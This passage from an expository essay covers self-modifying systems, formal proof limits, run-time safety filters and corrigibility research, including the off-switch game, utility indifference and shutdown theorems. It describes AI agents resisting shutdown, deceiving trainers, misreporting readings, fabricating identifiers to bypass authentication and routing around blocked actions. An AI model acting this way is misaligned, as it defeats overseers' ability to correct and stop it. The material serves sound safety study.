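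Update rules that preserve safety by design also fall outside the theorem. Such a rule let the learner keep changing *r* between 0 and 4 without *x* ever leaving its interval. Similarly, the bottle factory's program could be allowed to rewrite all of its scheduling code except the line that limits the gas.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about testing is stronger. For any finite set of tests, some program passes them all and fails on an input nobody tried. He also points out that verification takes time, so a system that starts running its new version before verification finishes has no guarantee in the meantime. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the old version running until the proof is complete, but this slows adaptation.

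### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving program called the Gödel machine. According to *Gödel Machines*, it can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever its designers know about the environment, and with a utility function, a numerical goal chosen by the user. A proof searcher generates pairs of possible proofs and programs until it finds a proof that running the paired program to rewrite the code will increase utility. Schmidhuber's overview of AI history, *2006* (2007), adds that a rewrite may destroy the proof searcher itself.

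The proof also has to show that the machine would not do better by continuing to search. In this sense, every rewrite is the best available, but only if the axioms are true. If the axioms describe a furnace incorrectly, the machine may use valid reasoning to conclude that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

A Gödel machine also rejects any rewrite it can't prove useful. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. But people adopt many improvements on experimental evidence, without proof. A Gödel machine could do this only if it first proved that doing so would be useful.

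The machine proves that a change will increase utility, which may have nothing to do with the bound an overseer cares about. The user has to build the bound into the goal or require a separate proof of it. The goal might also change during self-modification. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent will keep its utility function if it takes the effects of self-modification into account and judges the future by its present goals. An agent built to maximise utility at each moment has an incentive to change its utility function. These results assume that the agent knows what its changes will do, and they are of little help if the original goal was bad.

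### Trusting a successor

A machine that acts only on proofs faces a further difficulty if it wants to build a successor that reasons as well as it does. Suppose it does only what it can prove safe from a set of axioms *A*, and the successor would follow the same rule. The machine might reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action *b* only if *A* proves that *b* is safe.
2. If *A* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
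3. Whatever the successor does will therefore be safe.

The problem is the second line, which the machine would have to prove from *A* itself. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove a statement of this form only if it can prove that *b* is safe. The machine can therefore approve only actions that it could prove safe separately, but a successor is meant to decide on actions that the machine has not examined. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

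A special case shows why the restriction exists. Replacing "*b* is safe" with "0 = 1" turns the second line into "if *A* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this amounts to saying that *A* never proves that 0 = 1, i.e. that *A* is consistent. Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

A machine can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Suppose *A*₅ includes the assumption that everything *A*₄ proves is true, *A*₄ includes the same assumption about *A*₃, and so on down to *A*₀. A machine using *A*₅ can approve a successor that uses *A*₄, but after five generations the successor uses *A*₀, which includes no such assumption.

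The obstacle matters less for an outside overseer. Engineers who already accept *A* can approve a successor that uses it, because they don't have to justify *A* from within *A*. Some bounds don't depend on the successor's reasoning. For example, a fixed limit on the gas setting holds whatever the successor proves, so a machine can approve that part of the design without trusting the successor's conclusions.

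### Self-changes that damage learning

An agent can correctly prove that each change to itself is useful and still lose its ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; first titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*) studies agents that modify themselves only after proving that the change will immediately increase their utility.

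The danger comes from flexibility, which can be measured by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For example, a rule might label points on a line "plus" or "minus" according to the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree *d* can produce any labelling of *d* + 1 points, so with 20 data points, those of degree 19 can fit even random labels. A perfect fit then gives no reason to expect the right label for the next point. An agent that raises the degree whenever this increases its utility may seem to improve at every step while its fit to the data becomes a less and less reliable guide to new cases.

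Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Their proof that self-modification can destroy this guarantee assumes a utility function that rewards flexibility for its own sake, which a sensible designer might avoid. But without a cap on the VC dimension, other utility functions could also destroy the guarantee.

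The proposed remedy is to make every change pass two gates. It must improve the agent's results on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must keep the agent within a family of rules whose VC dimension is below a cap fixed in advance. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the agent's true error rate by at least a chosen amount *τ* (tau).

This also limits how many changes the agent can make. An agent that starts with an error rate of 30% can make at most ten changes if the best rule in the family has an error rate of 10% and *τ* is 2 percentage points. To go further, it needs a higher cap and enough data to support it, and each new cap needs its own guarantee. The theorem also assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source, which may not be true for an agent that keeps changing its surroundings.

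The gates are no use if the agent can rewrite them. Wang and colleagues suggest making them unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring any change to the gates to preserve the same cap, but they do not claim to have fully solved the problem. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) concludes from their work that an agent that damages its ability to learn may also stop responding to correction, because it has to learn from human feedback.

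### Cheaper proofs

AI systems now write proofs at scale in languages such as Lean, where a small program checks every step. This makes it much more practical to require a proof before each self-modification. It also weakens another of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments, that anything able to verify a general AI must itself be a general AI and therefore just as hard to verify. A proof checker can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones without understanding the AI or finding the proof itself. People can therefore rely on a proof even if an untrustworthy AI wrote it.

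But a proof checker can't verify that the proof's assumptions match the real system, or that the proved statement captures the intended requirement. "The gas setting never exceeds 200" is easy to state and prove, but that limit keeps the furnace below 1,600°C only if the engineers have described the burner and the furnace correctly. If a mechanic fits a larger burner, the furnace may overheat even though the proof is still valid. Nobody has yet stated a requirement as broad as "never harms anyone" precisely enough to prove that a program meets it.

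## Bounds enforced from outside the learner

Engineers who can't prove anything useful about a learner's program may still be able to prove something about a safety filter, a device placed between the learner and the world. The line of code that caps the gas setting at 200 is a very simple safety filter. It works because the learner sets the gas directly and the cap applies at once. Most bounds concern quantities that respond with a delay, such as a furnace's temperature or a car's distance from a wall, so a filter for these has to intervene while the quantity is still within its limits.

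### States from which it is already too late

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, so its state is still acceptable, but nothing can now prevent the crash.

The filter has to keep the car in a smaller set called the viability kernel, which contains every state from which some course of action keeps the system within its bounds forever. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) credits the idea to the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. Some actions may lead out of the kernel, but each state in it has at least one action that doesn't, and the filter makes sure the car takes such an action when necessary.

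If a system has finitely many states, engineers can find its kernel by elimination. They list all the acceptable states and cross out any from which no action is sure to lead to a state still on the list. Crossing out a state may leave others without a safe action, so they repeat the check until every remaining state has one. The remaining states are the kernel, and if there are none, no filter can guarantee the bound.

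Engineers often divide the range of a continuous quantity, such as speed, into a grid. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that the usual grid calculations can class unsafe states as safe, and offers a method whose only errors are to class safe states as unsafe.

### Braking before a wall

Suppose a learner drives a car straight towards a wall, and the car can brake at 5 m/s². From a speed of *v*, it takes *v*/5 seconds to stop and averages *v*/2 on the way, so it needs *v*²/10 metres. At 20 m/s, that is 40 metres. The kernel therefore contains the states in which the remaining distance *d* is at least *v*²/10.

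Before each action, the filter calculates where the car would end up. If *d* would still be at least *v*²/10, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it brakes as hard as it can. Suppose that once a second, the learner chooses to hold the car's speed at 20 m/s. With 65 metres left, another second at that speed would leave 45, so the filter allows it. The next second would leave only 25, so the filter brakes. A second later, the car is moving at 15 m/s with 27.5 metres left and needs 22.5 to stop.

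The proof that the car never hits the wall uses the margin *d* − *v*²/10. If the car brakes for *t* seconds, its speed falls to *v* − 5*t* and it covers *vt* − 2.5*t*² metres. The new margin is

(*d* − *vt* + 2.5*t*²) − (*v* − 5*t*)²/10 = *d* − *v*²/10,

which is the same as the old one. At each step, either the learner's action leaves the margin at zero or more, or the filter brakes and the margin stays as it was. A car that starts with a margin of at least zero therefore always keeps one.

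The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses its actions, so the learner's owner could replace it with a more inventive one without redoing the proof. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main advantages of such filters, and also that the proof gets no harder as the learner grows more complex. In terms of the law of requisite variety, braking is a single response that works for everything the learner might do.

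The proof depends on how hard the car can brake. If a wet road reduces its braking to 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and a filter that begins to brake at 40 metres will let it hit the wall at about 9 m/s. Engineers can allow for this by making the filter always keep a stopping distance of *v*²/8. The guarantee then covers any road on which the car can brake at 4 m/s² or better, but the filter will brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

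### Forms of safety filter

Engineers use "run-time assurance" as a general name for systems that check a controller's actions as it runs and change the unsafe ones. The braking filter is an example of the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from an untrusted controller to a simple backup when the system nears the edge of the safe set. The switch can be abrupt, which wears out equipment and alarms passengers.

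A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. This is a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter makes the smallest change to the learner's action that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*,

where *k* is a positive constant. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. For the car, *h* is the margin *d* − *v*²/10, and the condition limits the acceleration to at most 5(*kh*/*v* − 1). With *k* = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the two filters compare as follows:

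| Distance left | Simplex filter | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Passes the learner's action | Allows acceleration up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | Passes the learner's action | Allows a steady speed but no acceleration |
| 60 m | Passes the learner's action | Requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Requires braking at 5 m/s² |

The barrier filter gives a smoother ride, but it begins to restrict the learner much earlier.

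Shielding suits rules about sequences of separate actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), designers write the rules in a formal language and supply a rough model of the world with finitely many states. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the controller can always obey the rules. The shield then either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

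One example is a 100-litre water tank. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second when the valve is open, the outflow is between 0 and 1, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the learner from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. The algorithm derived the 93-litre limit from the rules and the model in less than a second, so the designers did not have to work it out.

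In another test, a program learned to drive a simulated car round a block. It learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas without one it was still crashing at the end of the run. When a shield works by replacing unsafe actions, the learner never encounters their results and may keep choosing them, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep this kind of shield in place after training.

For complicated systems, engineers often can't calculate the whole safe set, but they can keep checking whether a particular escape would still work. The F-16 fighter's ground-collision system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard, and takes over when that path comes too close to the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less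 than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The escape planner doesn't have to be trustworthy either, because a checker can confirm each plan before the vehicle relies on it. If the planner fails to find a new plan, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. A learner could therefore invent its own escape manoeuvres without weakening the guarantee, if the checker is sound.

The Robotarium is a laboratory whose robots anyone can control over the internet. Users upload whatever code they like, and a barrier filter prevents collisions, so the operators don't have to inspect the code. Verifying each upload would be prohibitively slow, and by Rice's theorem no method could verify all programs.

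A safety filter only helps if people leave it on. During development of the F-16 collision-avoidance system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They also let pilots turn it off, which made pilots trust it more.

### What a filter costs a language agent

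Developers now put similar filters between language models and the tools they use. In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) tested one with models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4 families. In each task, the model had to make two, four or six updates to a record. Only one of two servers was in charge at any moment. Sending an update to the other server, or making the same update twice, counted as a violation. Updates sometimes failed with no sign that they had. The filter either chose where to send each update or held it back.

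They ran 450 episodes with each of four versions of the filter. In 428 of the 450, the model proposed only valid updates, and the results for those were:

| Version of the filter | Violations | Tasks completed | Tasks confirmed as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information and control | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| Can't see which server is in charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can send updates to only one server | 0 | 410 | 410 |
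| Can't check whether an update worked | 0 | 410 | None |

All four versions were equally safe, but the loss of the agent's usefulness ranged from none to total. The full version needed 1,795 attempts to make 1,710 updates because it had to repeat those that failed. The version without information about which server was in charge was safe because it never sent anything. Zhong and Zhu designed both the servers and the filters, so the safety results mostly confirm that the filters worked as intended. The experiment is better evidence of how much a filter's usefulness depends on the information and actions available to it.

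Their theory explains the second row. If a filter can't distinguish between several situations, it needs an action that is safe in all of them. When either server might be in charge, the only such action is to hold the update. There may be no such action even if every pair of situations has a safe action in common. For example, if the safe actions are 1 and 2 in one situation, 2 and 3 in another, and 1 and 3 in a third, every pair shares one, but no action is safe in all three.

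Zhong and Zhu also prove that a filter can lose its guarantee if it doesn't use the agent's history. An agent may reach the same outward state through different histories and make different proposals as a result. If the filter must account for every proposal in every state, including combinations that never occur, it may classify no state as safe. Keeping the history, or using the current proposal as evidence of it, can restore the guarantee.

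Other recent results differ on whether such checks make an agent less capable. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) compares agents with and without a check on each tool call and reports a persistent gap between safety and capability. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a case in which checks improved both, because the blocked action would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. Whether a check helps or hinders the agent therefore depends partly on whether the actions it blocks would have ruined the task.

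### What the guarantee rests on

A filter's guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. Every action that could break the bound passes through the filter.
2. The filter's model of the world is right within a stated error.
3. A safe fallback is always available.
4. The filter can recognise the bad outcome from what it sees.

All four are reasonable for a car on a test track but much harder to satisfy for a language agent that can browse the web, run code, send messages and spend money.

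The car affects the wall only by moving, and the filter controls its brakes. An internet agent can act in many more ways. A filter on its payment tool will miss a payment that the agent persuades a person to make, or one made by a program that the agent left running on a rented computer. The operator can close some of these routes by removing tools or sending all network traffic through the filter. Messages to people are harder to deal with, because their effects depend on what the readers do.

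The second assumption is a problem for any bound that depends on how other people and programs behave. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that their method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. If something happens that the model rules out, the shield's guarantee no longer holds. Nobody has a model of the whole internet whose error is known. A spending limit, however, needs only a very small model. The operator has to know that money can leave the account only through the payment tool, and that the tool reports the amounts correctly.

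An internet agent can often stay safe by doing nothing, but not always. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent driving a car can cause a crash by refusing to steer. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave both copies unusable. Pandya and colleagues train a filter that detects danger and suggests how to avoid it. They report that in simulations it steers language agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving their performance. But because training only approximates the safe set, the filter doesn't provide the kind of proof available for the braking car.

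Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows how much the fourth assumption depends on the rule. His examples concern an assistant that handles email and payments:

- It must never transfer more than a set amount to anyone in a day.
- It must send nothing after the user withdraws permission.
- It must never email personal information to someone who is not on an approved list.

A program can enforce the first two by keeping a running total and recording the withdrawal. The third requires a judgment about what counts as personal information, and any judge will make mistakes. A stricter judge misses less personal information but blocks more harmless emails. Ray shows that for any given information there is a best possible trade-off between the two errors, which no combination of judges using the same information can beat. In some cases, the only way to guarantee a low enough miss rate is to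 block everything.

Some rules are impossible for any filter of this kind to enforce, however accurate it is. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The filter can't recall a payment once it has gone out, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation. A filter that never blocks permitted behaviour can enforce only rules whose violations become certain at a definite step, such as the payment that takes the day's total over the limit.

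Blocking an action may also change what the agent does next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models found other unsafe routes after a filter blocked the direct one, and made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. Developers therefore can't judge a filter solely by testing it on recordings of an agent that ran without one. The survey concludes that today's run-time monitors offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated improvement, but their guarantees cover only one or a few steps.

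The assumptions also have to hold for as long as the agent runs. Zhong and Zhu show that if the chance of any assumption in their model failing at a given step is at most *ε*, the chance of leaving the safe set within *H* steps is at most *Hε*. For the bottle factory's agents, which take 2.4 million actions a day, an *ε* of one in a billion limits that chance to 0.24% over a day but only to about 88% over a year.

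### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to very capable AI systems. The framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. In the braking example, the world model is the equation for the car's motion, the specification is that *d* never falls below zero, and the proof is the calculation showing that braking preserves the margin.

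Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model and that nobody can measure the state of the world accurately enough to apply formal proofs to it. Like Alfonseca and colleagues' objection to formal verification, this counts mainly against broad guarantees. For example, a proof that an AI will never help to cause a pandemic would require a model of human biology and of what people do with the AI's advice. Dickson also doubted that AI would make verification much easier in time to help. That now looks too pessimistic about proofs, which AI systems write at scale, but it may still be right about world models and specifications.

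In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) also wants to bring control theory into AI safety, but doubts that absolute guarantees suit language models, whose outputs are partly random. He suggests limits that hold with high probability may be more practical. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such limits too, so they and Perrier disagree mainly about how much to expect from strict proof.

Progress has been mostly on narrow rules. In 2024 the British research agency ARIA began a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach. Ray classes several recent filters for language agents as instances of it, although their developers report measured violation rates. *Soteria* (2026) goes further by verifying an agent's plan before it runs and enforcing the rules during the run. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before and after the agent uses it. For example, the contract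 for a tool that cancels reservations could require that the reservation exists and belongs to the customer. Such contracts can guarantee that the agent follows a company's booking rules, but they don't include a model of the wider world.

### Changes approved in advance

American medical device regulation allows a form of bounded adaptation. The maker of a device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing it in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a scanner better than a learning program that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

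The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things in a plan:

- **A description of the modifications**, specific enough for the FDA to review each one.
- **A modification protocol**, which sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release the update.
- **An impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

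Suppose a program looks for tumours in chest scans. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on scans from new hospitals, as long as each new version finds at least 90% of the tumours in a separate test set and raises no more false alarms than before. If a version fails, the maker can't release it under the plan. Using the program to diagnose heart disease would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

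A plan limits how the program may change, so the FDA has to know in advance what kinds of change to expect, which rules out open-ended adaptation. The safety filter on the car limits what the program may do, so it needs no list of expected changes. But a plan can cover a program whose mistakes no filter could recognise, such as one that looks for tumours, since a filter that could spot every missed tumour would make the program unnecessary.

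The resulting guarantee is statistical, and it weakens with repeated use. If a substandard version has a 5% chance of passing the test, and the maker independently tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A plan that allows frequent updates therefore needs stricter tests, fresh test data, or monitoring that can catch a bad version after release.

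## Corrigibility in an adaptive system

Detecting a bad version of a program helps only if people can then withdraw it. A medical scanner cannot prevent this, but a capable learner might have both the means and a reason to do so. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being shut down, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

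They ask at least four things of a corrigible system:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Corrigibility limits only how a system responds to correction, whereas a safety filter limits what the system does to the world. The bottle factory's program could keep inventing schedules that nobody had foreseen, as long as it stopped when the manager told it to. This makes corrigibility an attractive bound for an open-ended learner, because the overseer doesn't have to list the learner's possible behaviours in advance.

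Corrigibility can't replace a limit on furnace temperature, because a corrigible program can still ruin a furnace before anyone tells it to stop. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a corrigible assistant can do more harm than good, and one that ignores its off switch can still be beneficial on balance. *Human Control* (2023) instead counts the shutdown problem as solved if the agent's expected benefit to people isn't negative.

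### Four readings of a correction

Suppose the manager of the bottle factory sees a furnace crack that the controller's sensors can't detect and turns down the gas. The controller's response depends on how its design treats her action.

A controller that treats an operator's correction as a disturbance will cancel it, and a better controller will cancel more of it. If an operator closes the valve on a furnace that the controller is set to hold at 1,500°C, the temperature falls and the controller opens the valve again. Ashby's homeostat did much the same. When he reversed one connection by hand, its switches moved until another connection had reversed too.

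Suppose instead that the controller loses points each time the manager corrects it. It will then search for behaviour that leads to fewer corrections. Running the furnace more gently would work, but so would reporting a lower temperature than the real one.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby showed how a correction can work by changing the target. He added a controller, C, to his game between D and R. C sets the target letter, and R must produce it. In the small table, R can force any of the three letters, so C can call for *a*, *b*, *a*, *c* and get that sequence whatever D plays. C has complete control because R can cancel disturbances. Similarly, if the manager can lower the furnace controller's target to 1,200°C, a better furnace controller will reach the new temperature sooner and hold it more steadily.

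A correction can also be a veto, which rejects the present behaviour without naming a replacement. Ashby's vetoer, for example, kept the regulator from resting until the outcome was acceptable. The manager can use a veto without knowing the right gas setting, but the controller may try several more bad settings before it finds a good one.

A more able learner is therefore harder to correct if it treats corrections as disturbances or penalties, and easier if it treats them as targets. A veto keeps working only while the learner can't tamper with the signal. Ashby assumed that R must obey C, but a designer has to find a way to ensure that it does.

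### The homeostat and its trainer

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby reports training a homeostat by punishment. He connected three units and set the rule that when he pushed the first magnet, the second had to move the opposite way. If it didn't, he forced the third magnet to an extreme position, which made the switches change. On the first two tests the second magnet moved the same way as the first, and he applied the punishment each time. On the third, fourth and fifth tests it moved the opposite way.

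Ashby pointed out that the trainer in such an experiment is part of the system. His hand responded to the second magnet and acted on the third, so one of the machine's feedback loops ran through him. The trainer need not be a person, since a glass plate served as the trainer for the pike that swam into it.

A homeostat stops switching when the punishment stops, whatever the reason. The machine could not prevent Ashby from punishing it, so the punishment ended only when it satisfied his rule. Other learners may be able to end the punishment another way. The psychologist Mowrer put a rat on a metal grid that gave it shocks, and it jumped, squealed and bit the grid until it happened to press a pedal that turned off the current. After ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. Mowrer had installed the pedal for that purpose, but if he had been using the shocks to teach the rat something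 else, the pedal would have let it end the shocks without learning what he intended.

Suppose a learner picks settings at random until its penalties stop. If 5 settings in 1,000 produce the behaviour the trainer wants, and another 5 keep the trainer from noticing or reacting, the learner is equally likely to end up with either kind. If it gains new abilities and 45 settings can now keep the trainer from noticing or reacting, it has a 90% chance of ending up with one of those 45.

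Soares and colleagues reject adding a further penalty for deceiving the trainer or blocking the shutdown button, because it gives the learner a reason to search for ways of misleading people that fall outside the designer's definition of deception. They want a system that has no incentive to search for such loopholes. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

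### The off-switch game

One way to remove a learner's incentive to resist correction is to make it unsure what people want and let it treat their corrections as evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise value for a human without knowing exactly what they value. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

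Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot's probability for +10 is *p*, acting at once has an expected value of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. A human who never makes a mistake would allow only the good action, so deferring is worth 10*p*. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth

10(1 − *e*)*p* − 10*e*(1 − *p*) = 10(*p* − *e*).

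| Robot's belief in +10 | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

When the robot is 60% confident that its action is right, it does better to defer, even to the fallible human, but at 95% it does better to act. The two options are equally good when the robot's confidence, *p*, equals 1 − *e*, where *e* is the human's error rate. The robot therefore has a reason to defer only while it is more likely than the human to be wrong.

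Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of the result for a human who makes no mistakes. The robot then never gains by disabling its switch, and it loses by doing so if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. But if the robot is certain what the human wants and expects the human to make any mistakes, it no longer has a reason to wait for the human's decision. They accept this conclusion in some cases, arguing that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

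Learning can remove an adaptive system's reason to defer to humans, because it reduces the system's uncertainty. Suppose the robot starts out 60% confident that its action is good and receives independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the action is good as if it is bad. Its confidence rises to 75% after one piece and 86% after two, at which point it no longer has a reason to defer to the human who errs 20% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same danger in a robot that is too certain about what an irrational human wants.

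If the robot's confidence is justified, this does no harm on average, because acting is worth more to the human than waiting. But people need an off switch most when a machine is confidently wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, expecting to be able to stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more and try to find out, but it would still resist any attempt to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain only about the questions its programmers left open, and their mistake was in how they framed the goal.

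*The Oversight Game* cites a result by Garber and colleagues that even an agent with the right goals may resist shutdown if it has information the human lacks. For example, a furnace controller might ignore a manager's order to stop if it has data, unavailable to the manager, showing that a sudden stop would crack the furnace. Ignoring the order would sometimes be the better decision, but the manager couldn't tell such a case from one in which the controller was mistaken.

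### Utility indifference and safe interruption

A different approach tries to make the agent indifferent to its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that acts, sees whether its programmers press the button, and acts again. They want to combine its normal utility function, *U*ₙ, with another, *U*ₛ, that rewards shutting down, so as to meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
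2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises *U*ₙ.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't reliably make an agent indifferent to shutdown. Suppose the agent expects 100 units of utility if it keeps running. If shutting down gives it 60, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down gives it 140, it has a reason to make them press the button, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. A reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives, but only until the utility it expects from running changed.

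Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, keeps adjusting the reward. If someone presses the button after action *a*, the agent receives *U*ₛ plus a correction

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*],

where E stands for the expected value. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it will shut down when someone does, and that it won't pay any cost, however small, merely to change the chance of a press.

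For the same reason, however, the agent won't accept any loss of *U*ₙ to preserve its ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for cranes, and making them obey a stop command would reduce *U*ₙ by 1 unit but prevent a loss of 1,000 units of *U*ₛ if someone pressed the button. The correction would compensate for the 1,000-unit loss anyway, so the agent considers only the 1-unit loss and leaves out the stop command.

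The agent also has an incentive to get its button pressed when it is unlucky. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 units for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the correction gives the agent 10 after a press as well. It builds the arm because it then expects 10 either way. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing damage whenever it was unlucky, so that people would press the button for it.

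Shutdown can be hard to define. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent told to shut down halfway through constructing a building should drop the controls of its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or stay partly active for days to take the building down.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed safely interruptible agents in 2016. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), the key is to treat an interruption as internal to the agent rather than as something its environment does to it. Suppose a fast schedule earns the factory's program 10 points and a slow one earns 8, but the manager interrupts half of the fast runs, which then earn nothing. If the program learns from the interrupted runs, the fast schedule is worth 5 points on average, so the program will switch to the slow schedule or look for a way to run the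 fast one unnoticed. If it leaves interrupted runs out of its learning, it still estimates the fast schedule at 10 points and has no incentive to hide its fast runs.

But the program then keeps choosing the fast schedule, so the manager has to keep stopping it. The program is easy to interrupt because it learns nothing from interruptions. If the manager also wants it to change its behavior, she has to teach it another way.

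### Thornley's theorems and proposal

Soares and colleagues mostly studied agents that maximise a utility function. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how much of the difficulty remains under weaker assumptions. The agent in Thornley's theorems can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose it expects a 50% chance that people will press the button, and can lower this to 10% or raise it to 90%. If it values continued running at 10 and shutdown at 0, leaving the button alone is worth 5, trying to prevent a press is worth 9, and trying to cause one is worth 1.

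Three theorems describe when an agent will interfere:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will pay a cost now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

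In the example, preventing a press of the shutdown button gains the agent 4 units of reward. If the gain comes one step later and the agent values next-step rewards at 90% of immediate ones, it will give up as much as 3.6 units of immediate reward to prevent the press. If it values them at 10%, it will give up at most 0.4. Giving more weight to future rewards, which makes an agent good at long projects, therefore also gives it more reason to resist shutdown.

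Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to one condition of the first theorem, that the agent doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found in the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and continuing after the request would also be disobedient.

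An order to stop can work on an agent that cares what people want. Thornley worries that designers may be unable to guarantee that an agent cares, in which case it may give the order little weight. Thornley's theorems don't establish that real systems will resist shutdown. Thornley presents them mainly as a guide for designers, who must make sure that an agent violates at least one of the theorems' conditions.

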